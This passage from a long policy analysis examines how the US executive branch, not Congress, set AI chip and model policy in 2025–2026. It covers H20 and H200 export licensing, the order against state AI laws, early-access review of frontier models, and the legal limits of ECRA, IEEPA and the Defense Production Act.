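Blackburn explained her change of mind in a floor speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said. Congress had not passed online privacy rules or bills against AI imitations of people's voices and faces, but states had, so a ban on state laws would have removed existing protections without replacing them.

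Outside the budget process, preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven members of the Democratic caucus would have had to agree, and they had little reason to do so unless they got strong federal rules in return. Supporters of federal rules needed Republican votes and Trump's signature, and the White House and much of the industry wanted preemption. State laws were the main leverage that opponents of preemption had, so giving up those laws before getting federal rules would have reduced the pressure on Congress to write a national law.

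A broad AI law would therefore probably have to settle both what the federal rules require and which state laws they replace. A chip bill can avoid the question of state laws because export controls are already federal and states have no competing rules. That makes chip bills easier to pass separately, but adding them to a wider AI package could tie them to the fight over state laws.

### What stopped each measure

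| Measure | Furthest point in 2025 | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Introduced in both chambers | Committee |
| GAIN AI Act | Passed by the Senate in the defense bill | Negotiations between the chambers, after White House lobbying |
| Moratorium in the budget bill | Passed by the House | Senate floor |
| Preemption in the defense bill | Draft language circulated in Congress | Negotiations over the final text, after opposition in both parties |

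None of these measures lost a cloture vote, and Trump vetoed none of them. The threat of a filibuster or veto, which Krehbiel's model emphasizes, may still have influenced what members tried, but committees, party leaders and a small group of negotiators visibly blocked the measures.

In the defense bill negotiations, the White House could stop a provision more easily than it could add one. It opposed GAIN and supported preemption in the same weeks, and negotiators left out both. NVIDIA also got only one of the two outcomes it wanted, since Huang was telling members of Congress that differing state AI laws would hold the industry back.

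GAIN's failure fits the presidential preference hypothesis well. The White House lobbied against the bill while Trump was considering whether to let NVIDIA sell more powerful chips to China. ECRA also gave the administration little reason to compromise. Some officials questioned the need for GAIN because the Commerce Department could already control chip exports, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. That power let the administration tighten or loosen controls, and GAIN would have limited its freedom to loosen them.

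Preemption fits the deadlock hypothesis better. Trump wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, but it did not, and he signed an executive order on them later in December. There is less evidence about the Chip Security Act, which may not have been a priority for the committees that held it.

After GAIN's defeat, Sen. Jim Banks (2026) wrote that the administration had put the bill's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 exports. BIS can withdraw a rule, unlike a law, without asking Congress.

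## January 2025 to December 2026: compute policy by presidential decision

The second Trump administration changed policy on AI chips repeatedly without any new chip law from Congress. It mostly loosened controls on sales to China until early 2026, then restricted access to some AI models and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Some of these decisions were published rules, while others were letters, requests or deals with a single company.

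| Date | What the administration did | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Ended Biden's reporting duties for large AI models and clusters | Executive order |
| April 2025 | Required a license to sell NVIDIA's H20 to China | Letter to the company |
| May 13, 2025 | Stopped the Diffusion Rule before most of it applied | BIS announcement |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Licenses and a private agreement |
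| December 11, 2025 | Acted against state AI laws | Executive order |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way for H200 sales to China, for a 25 percent payment | Social media post, tariff and BIS rule |
| March 2026 | Drafted and dropped a permit system for chip exports worldwide | Draft BIS rule |
| June 2, 2026 | Asked developers for early access to powerful models | Executive order |
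| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Made Anthropic withdraw two models | Export controls applied to one company |
| June 2026 | Had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Request to the company |
| November 19, 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers | BIS rule |

### Undoing Biden's measures

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) quotes him calling its requirement to share safety test results one of Biden's most "radical practices". The revocation also ended the reports on large computing clusters, which Trump could do without Congress because the reports depended on an executive order.

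BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but it did not formally remove the rule until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the 18 months in between, the national caps remained in the regulations, but nobody enforced them. Companies were also unsure whether other parts of the rule still applied, because some of those parts had repeated or strengthened earlier BIS guidance.

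Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements for the rule, including a stricter worldwide license system, controls aimed at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia, and a series of direct deals. The administration eventually tried some version of all three.

Presidential compute policy in this period began with deals over access to chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes one in which the United Arab Emirates agreed to American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The deals based a country's access on what it offered, whereas the Diffusion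 Rule would have based it mainly on the country's group and cap.

Biden had based both of his measures on powers that older laws gave the executive, so Trump could use the same powers to undo them. How he used them depended on his own preferences. Deadlock does not explain what he did, since Congress had not tried and failed to repeal either measure.

### The H20: a letter, a reversal and a share of the revenue

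The administration's first major decision on chip sales to China was to restrict them. On April 9, 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, which the company had designed to stay just below the 2023 limits. BIS can do this with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company for a product that the published rules allow. It had stopped NVIDIA's A100 and H100 sales the same way in 2022. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use.

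In July the administration reversed its position. NVIDIA announced that officials had assured it that it would receive licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. House Republican John Moolenaar objected to the sales.

In August NVIDIA and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed chips. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Congress had no part in setting the rate, and weeks later NVIDIA reported that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the deal. The deal raised little money because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

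The April letter is a clear case of delegated power. Officials used existing authority under unified government, and no bill on the H20 had failed beforehand. The reversal had more to do with what the president wanted. BIS had justified the export control as protection against Chinese supercomputers, but the administration then used it to bargain for magnets and later for revenue. Neither hypothesis is enough by itself, since ECRA gave the administration the power to require a license but did not specify when to grant one.

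### Permission to sell the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. Congressional negotiators had just released the defense bill without the GAIN AI Act.

Five weeks later, BIS turned the announcement into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips, that the sale would not delay any American order, and that it would not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

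Those conditions resemble the backlog test in GAIN. But the rule gave American buyers no notice of a planned sale and no right to buy the chips first. A startup that wanted them would have to rely on NVIDIA's certificate and on BIS to check it. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

The change applied only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presumptively deny licenses for chips shipped there directly from another country, or to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. NVIDIA has its chips made in Taiwan, so it would have to bring H200s to the United States first, where an independent American laboratory would test a sample from each batch.

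Routing China-bound chips through the United States also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. On January 14, the day before the rule appeared, Trump used a 1962 trade law to put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for uses such as American data centers. An importer would owe $7,500 on an H200 that entered the country with a declared value of $30,000 and then went on to China. Customs officers already know how to collect a tariff, whereas the August agreement on the H20 had depended on the companies handing over part of their revenue.

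Critics warned of a large transfer of computing power. Fudan University's review quotes Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that BIS could hardly check what happened to the chips once in China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warned that exporting every newly eligible chip could narrow America's technological lead.

Exports on that scale had not happened by September. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the government granted licenses in May, but NVIDIA said they had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Chinese customers may have had their own reasons not to buy, so the low sales are not evidence that the conditions worked.

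Many members of Congress had wanted to keep the controls that Trump loosened. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren, GAIN's Democratic sponsor, argued that Congress should set export policy by law, rather than have it settled in negotiations with China that included technology executives. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let critical technology go abroad, and that Trump had created "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

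That description is hard to square with the H200 decision, though it fits some of the administration's other actions better.

The president made chip sales to China easier, while the failed GAIN bill would have made them harder. This is the reverse of the popular version of the deadlock argument, in which a president does what Congress tried and failed to do. If GAIN had become law, BIS could not have licensed an H200 sale without first giving Americans a chance to buy the chips. Deadlock therefore protected the president's decision, much as Barber, Bolton and Thrower's account of unilateral action would predict, but his own preference explains why he made it. The White House had lobbied against GAIN only weeks earlier.

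### An order against state AI laws

Congress had refused twice in one year to block state AI laws, so on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order as a substitute, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some federal internet funding to the states that had them. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* gives March 11, 2026, as the deadline for Commerce's list and names Colorado and California as the most likely targets. The order threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding but left their laws in force, while the provision that Congress rejected would have blocked those laws directly.

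White House advisers also had to write a proposal for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The order listed subjects that the proposal must leave to the states, including child safety, state governments' own use of AI, and "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general changes to permitting. A state could keep its own rules on where companies build data centers or how they get electricity and water. It might also be able to require data centers to report how many AI chips they hold, but the order does not define compute infrastructure precisely enough to be sure.

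The exception applied only to the proposed federal law, so it did not prevent the task force from suing a state over its data center rules.

Trump's attempt to override state AI laws is the best example of the deadlock hypothesis in his second term. He publicly asked Congress for the policy, Congress did not enact it, and within days he issued a weaker version by executive order. The episode also shows that an order can achieve little when no existing statute gives the president the power he wants. Export law let Trump allow H200 sales to China, but no similar law let him cancel state legislation.

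### The draft rule for permits worldwide

In early March 2026 news leaked that the Commerce Department was considering much broader control over chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip shipments to anywhere in the world. The conditions would become stricter as the purchase grew. Fudan University's account of the leaks gives the sizes in GB300s, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips:

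| Size of purchase | Reported treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s, or the equivalent | Light review, probably through an exemption from the usual license |
| From 1,000 to 200,000 | Approval from the American government before applying for a license |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security promises from the host government, and "matching investment" in American AI |

A university in Spain that wanted 500 chips would probably have had little trouble getting them. A Spanish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would have needed advance approval from the U.S. government, and might have had to explain what its data center was for and who would rent the chips. For 250,000 chips, the Spanish government would have had to make commitments, and the buyer would have had to invest in the American AI industry.

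Unlike Biden's Diffusion Rule, the draft seems to have had no national caps, but its limits would have applied to close allies too. It would also have made investment promises like those in the Gulf deals a general condition for the largest projects.

Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, thought such a rule could help keep chips from the wrong buyers. But he considered the license requirements too broad and worried that the administration meant to use them to bargain with allies. The promise of matching investment gives that concern some support, since investing in an American AI company does not prevent chips in an allied country from reaching China.

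The White House distanced itself from the draft almost immediately. One official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", and another described it as a very early set of ideas. The Commerce Department said it was considering new rules but that they would not resemble Biden's. On March 13, about a week after the first reports, the White House budget office's website listed the draft as withdrawn, without explanation.

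Three days later Commerce moved in the opposite direction by opening a new phase of its program to promote AI exports. Starting on April 1, groups of American companies could propose packages of chips, storage, models, security and applications for foreign customers.

No bill to require permits worldwide had failed in Congress, so deadlock cannot explain why Commerce wrote the draft. ECRA may have made the draft possible, but the administration abandoned it. Delegated power determines which options officials have. Their choice in this case depended on an argument inside the executive branch, and the public saw only the outcome.

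### Early access to new AI models

In June 2026 the administration began to intervene in the release of AI models, after opposing Biden's reporting requirements for 16 months. It had first planned a larger role. Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, reports that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for an executive order, then canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, no longer the White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. They feared that the order would slow American developers, and there was also concern that voluntary reviews might become a licensing system. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

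The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated June 2. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
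3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on will be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

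The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so a public release could be later. The order covers cyber capabilities and does not mention biological weapons or the amount of compute used in training. A company could check whether it had reached the compute threshold in Biden's order, but it cannot apply Trump's test itself because the test is secret.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

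### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5.

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An online AI service usually has no reliable way to check each user's citizenship, which probably explains why a ban on foreign users led to a withdrawal for Americans too.

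It was an awkward use of a law written for goods and technical information. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, BIS could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. The Diffusion Rule had created a category for model weights, but the administration had abandoned that rule a year earlier.

Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to making such vetting permanent, but said cooperating was the best way to make the models more widely available.

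Security fears were the reported reason for the action against Anthropic. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggested another motive. The administration had been disputing Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude for almost a year and had called the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI also had to limit a model, GPT-5.6, which weakens the idea that the dispute was the only reason. But OpenAI negotiated a slower release, while Anthropic lost models that customers were already using.

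### Did the administration create a licensing system?

Critics with different politics concluded that the supposedly voluntary order had in effect set up mandatory approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, made this argument on June 26 and cited the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached much the same conclusion in August. By then the administration had reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it.

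In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the framework was still secret, outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who could see it, or whether a developer in the program could share a model with foreign governments.

In the order, the administration presents the program as cooperation with an industry that it refuses to burden with regulation. A developer may decline to take part, and the order creates no penalty for doing so. Both June interventions preceded the framework, so neither was strictly an application of it.

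The critics have the better argument about the practical effect. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model knows that Commerce has already made one company withdraw its best products, so it can see the risk of refusing even without a formal penalty. But "licensing" makes the system sound more orderly than it is. Model developers have no published threshold to design around, whereas exporters of H200s can read in the Federal Register what they must certify, and they receive decisions on their applications. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the combination of official opposition to regulation and case-by-case intervention a "shadow AI policy", which seems closer to what happened in June.

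Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the June order was less of a change than many people thought, because the administration already preferred to govern through broad executive discretion. The record on chips supports this. In both the H20 and Anthropic cases, officials imposed a restriction on a single company and then lifted it after talks, without a public rulemaking.

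Congressional deadlock is a weak explanation for the policy on models. The administration rejected mandatory licensing in its own order, so it was not using executive power to replace a licensing law that Congress had refused to pass. It used export powers that Congress had delegated in 2018, but so broadly that few members could have foreseen it when they voted. The president decided when to use those powers and when to stop according to his own preferences.

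### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The newest BIS rule addresses chip rental, a gap Congress had known about for years. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A data center in Malaysia could therefore import NVIDIA chips and rent them to a company in Beijing without violating the controls on physical shipments.

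The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to ship or transfer an AI chip if the seller knows that the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Compute counts as significant when the total exceeds 12 million TPP. For H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

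This is a low threshold. The H200s themselves would draw about half a megawatt at full power, which is very little for a modern AI data center.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its customers' chips among data centers that work as one system. If three linked sites each rent 300 H200s to Chinese companies, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but the total is about 14.2 million, which is over the limit. A later change in who uses the chips could itself require a license, for example if a data center bought them to serve Malaysian banks and then switched them to a large Chinese customer.

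BIS thus regulated rented computing by attaching a condition to the sale or transfer of the chips, which ECRA already covered, rather than by declaring every rental an export. The Remote Access Security Act would have let BIS require licenses for the remote use itself.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government cites a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert the chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction, so Microsoft could still supply its own data center in Malaysia fairly easily. The GAIN AI Act had offered large American cloud companies a similar advantage.

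The rule uses "SI" where earlier rules used "AI" because Trump ordered the government in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name did not change which chips BIS controls. The rule also formally deleted the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights. Five months earlier, Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic's models without relying on that category.

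BIS issued the rule but announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff (BIS, 2026). This was an unusual admission for an agency to make about its own regulation, and it followed a public dispute over a Singapore company called Megaspeed.

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict sales to the company. Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former leader. Singapore said it had investigated the company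 over possible false declarations about where servers were going, and Malaysia had opened its own inquiry.

Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. If he was right about Lutnick, Commerce had the power to act against Megaspeed earlier but chose to wait.

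The administration addressed remote access by attaching a condition to chip sales, and it did not need the bill that the House had passed and the Senate had not. It could have attached the same condition in 2025, while it was loosening the controls on the H20. The rule is therefore a weaker example of a president filling a gap left by Congress than its timing suggests. The deadlock hypothesis would also lead us to expect that Trump had pressed the Senate to pass the bill, but there is little sign that he did.

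The rule's timing suggests several influences. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had described a small group inside the administration working on such a rule. Drafting therefore began before the final weeks of the Megaspeed scandal, though those weeks may explain when it ended. Morrison Foerster also points to predictions of intense oversight by Congress, where Democrats had just won both chambers. Members can put pressure on an administration through hearings and the threat of stricter laws without enacting a bill.

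BIS issued the rule under ECRA without advance notice, as it usually does, and will take comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. The new Congress will have been in session for about six weeks by then.

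## What the law lets the executive do, and how long its rules last

A president can make compute policy without new legislation only where the Constitution or an existing law gives him the power. Five powers matter most for AI chips, and none of them clearly allows a full registry of chips held inside the United States.

| Power | What it reaches | Could it support registration of chips held in the United States? |
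|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Exports, re-exports, transfers abroad and some foreign-made products | Partly, if the records help to enforce export controls |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, during a declared emergency | Only for chips with a foreign owner or user |
| Defense Production Act | Information about industry's capacity to support national defense | Yes for a survey, less clearly for a permanent registry |
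| Section 232 tariffs | Imports that threaten national security | Only for a record made when a chip enters the country |
| Procurement | The terms on which the government buys | Only for companies that sell to the government |

### Exports

ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), directs the president to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. If an American company ships a chip to a buyer in Singapore (an export), the buyer sends it on to a company in Malaysia (a re-export), and that company sells it to another Malaysian company (an in-country transfer), BIS can require a license for each step. A sale from the American company to a buyer in Ohio would need no license, because an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

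The act covers foreign companies as well as American ones if the item is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It does not specify when a chip made in Taiwan meets that condition. BIS decides this through its own rules on foreign products made with American technology. Much of the agency's power over the world's chip supply therefore depends on how it interprets that phrase.

The best argument for domestic registration rests on two less prominent powers. BIS can demand information from anyone if the information is "necessary to carry out" the act, and it can require identification of controlled items where feasible. BIS could argue that to catch smugglers who buy from American resellers, it needs to know who last bought a chip. On that reading, it could require manufacturers to put readable serial numbers on AI chips and require sellers to report their American customers.

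The argument weakens as the registry expands. A hospital in Iowa that keeps its chips until they wear out has nothing to do with exports, and under ECRA, officials may restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" for security and foreign policy. There is probably an adequate legal basis for recording first sales, but probably not for requiring every owner to report every move of its chips.

### Emergencies

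Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, IEEPA lets him investigate, regulate or block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and demand records of them. These powers last as long as the emergency, which lapses unless he renews it each year.

That could cover a data center in Texas with an Emirati owner, or one that rents its chips to a Chinese company. It would not cover an American company that uses its own chips for its own work. A registry built on this law would therefore leave out much of the computing power it is supposed to reveal, including any that American AI developers own and use themselves.

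### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the strongest basis for collecting information inside the country, because it applies to companies whether or not they export. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS has long used it for mandatory surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a 3D printing survey of about 500 manufacturers, which, according to Newsroom America, relies on the act.

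A one-time survey asking data centers how many AI chips they hold would fit that practice well. A permanent duty to report every sale would be harder to defend as an industry study, although Biden's order went partway there by using the act to require continuing reports on large clusters. Enforcement would also be weak. The maximum fine for willfully withholding information is $10,000, much less than the price of a single H200, though an individual could face up to a year in prison.

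A registry under this act would also depend on Congress continuing to renew the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four permanent provisions, and the power to demand information is not one of them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years. The latest lapse ran from October to November 2025, when Congress extended the act to January 30, 2026. The next defense bill extended it to September 30, 2026.

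A stopgap spending bill then moved the Defense Production Act's expiration date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the bill in early September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The information power was therefore still in force in early December, but it would lapse within days unless Congress acted. On December 7 the House and Senate still disagreed over how to fund the government after the deadline (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026). A separate bill would extend the act by five years and change some of its terms (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

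The administration has used the act despite the uncertainty. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that Trump said in October he would invoke it to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. But that was a spending power, so we can learn little from it about how far the information power extends.

### Tariffs and government contracts

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. Because that tariff exempts chips for American data centers, importers have a reason to tell customs officers where their chips are going. The government could probably use those declarations to list the chips' first destinations. The list would miss later resales and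 chips made and packaged entirely in the United States, which may become more common as new factories open.

A 1949 law lets the president set purchasing policies that make government buying more economical and efficient, and agencies could ask cloud companies to register their chips as a condition of a contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the government and own very large numbers of AI chips, so a few contracts could cover much of the country's stock. But a company could refuse by giving up the government's business, and a court might question whether a registry has enough to do with efficient purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors' employees partly because they thought it went beyond the 1949 law.

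The government can also use procurement to punish a company. After the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued in March 2026. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

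### Why exports are the easiest route

ECRA frees BIS from most of the procedures that slow other agencies. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), work under its export control provisions is not subject to two important parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate:

- The sections on making rules, including the usual notice and comment period.
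- The sections on court review, which normally let someone harmed by a rule ask a judge to cancel it as unlawful, unreasonable or badly explained.

The export law of 1979 had the same exemption as ECRA, but in it Congress also said that it wanted regulators to seek public comment where practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). ECRA's section on procedure has no such statement.

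A company can still sue on the grounds that a rule violates the Constitution or that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, and it can contest a fine at a hearing. Courts rarely accept the argument that BIS exceeded its powers. In 2020 BIS put a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The subsidiary sued, arguing that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It held that ECRA ruled out ordinary judicial review, and that the company would need to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

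Chip companies face much the same obstacle. Even if NVIDIA persuaded a judge that BIS chose a foolish threshold for total processing performance (TPP), the judge could not cancel the rule for that reason under ECRA.

The other laws give the executive less protection from delay and court review. Rules under the Defense Production Act normally require at least 30 days for comments, and courts can review them in the usual way. A president who wants a chip policy quickly therefore has good legal reasons to write it as an export control, even if the problem is partly domestic. This may explain some of the more unusual measures of 2026, such as using export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models from American users.

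Congress kept one check for itself, which is access to license information. BIS must keep this information confidential from the public but cannot withhold it from the responsible congressional committees if the chair or the senior minority member requests it.

### How far courts would defer

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, and ECRA exempts BIS from those provisions. *Loper Bright* is therefore a greater threat to a domestic registry under the Defense Production Act than to a chip rule under ECRA, even though BIS's reach depends on a phrase about jurisdiction.

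The major questions doctrine could matter more. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before making a decision of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies to switch from coal to cleaner sources. Opponents of a domestic chip registry could argue that Congress would have mentioned a registry if it had meant to allow one. Restrictions on sales to China are safer, because ECRA explicitly directs the president to control exports for security reasons.

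In February 2026, the Supreme Court considered how the doctrine applies to emergency powers. Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from most of the world, and importers sued. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. The main question was whether the power to "regulate" importation included the power to impose tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court treated taxing as a separate power, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

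Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026). But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) noted in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to strike down the tariffs, and the dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. So it's unclear whether a majority would use the doctrine against an export control.

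The ruling left IEEPA's power to block transactions in place. It also decided nothing about section 232, which has a stronger record in court. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil under that section, so the chip tariff has a precedent that the emergency tariffs lacked.

### Can the government charge for a license?

The president's agreements to take a share of chip revenue are the most legally doubtful part of the record. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match what they use. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. The 15 percent share of H20 sales is also based entirely on value.

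The government has two possible defenses. NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the charge, which makes it look less like a tax. Many of the chips also came from Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China was arguably never exported from an American state.

Neither defense addresses ECRA's own ban on application fees. The U.S. Code provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The administration could reply that it takes a share of later sales and doesn't charge for handling the application. That is hard to accept if a company must agree to pay to get the license. The tariff ruling further weakens the administration's position. ECRA gives the president a power to control exports, and by the Court's reasoning, a power to control does not necessarily include a power to charge.

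The 25 percent payment on H200s is easier to defend legally because it takes the form of an import tariff. But the tariff applies to chips that enter the United States for testing and then leave for China, and not to the same chips going to American data centers. A court that looked at the tariff's effect rather than its form might conclude that it was a tax on exports.

A court may never rule on either arrangement. No chipmaker appears to have sued over them. The importers in *Learning Resources* wanted their money back, but NVIDIA agreed to pay because otherwise it could sell nothing, and it could lose its licenses by suing. Ordinary taxpayers and rival companies would struggle to show that the payments harmed them enough to give them a right to sue.

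### Free speech and AI models

Export controls on chips raise few free-speech problems because chips are machines. A registry would compel companies to disclose facts about their business, which courts often allow. Controls on AI models are more open to free-speech challenges, because a model is a file and the government would be deciding who may share it.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing his encryption code. An appeals court panel ruled 2–1 for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court issued a new decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

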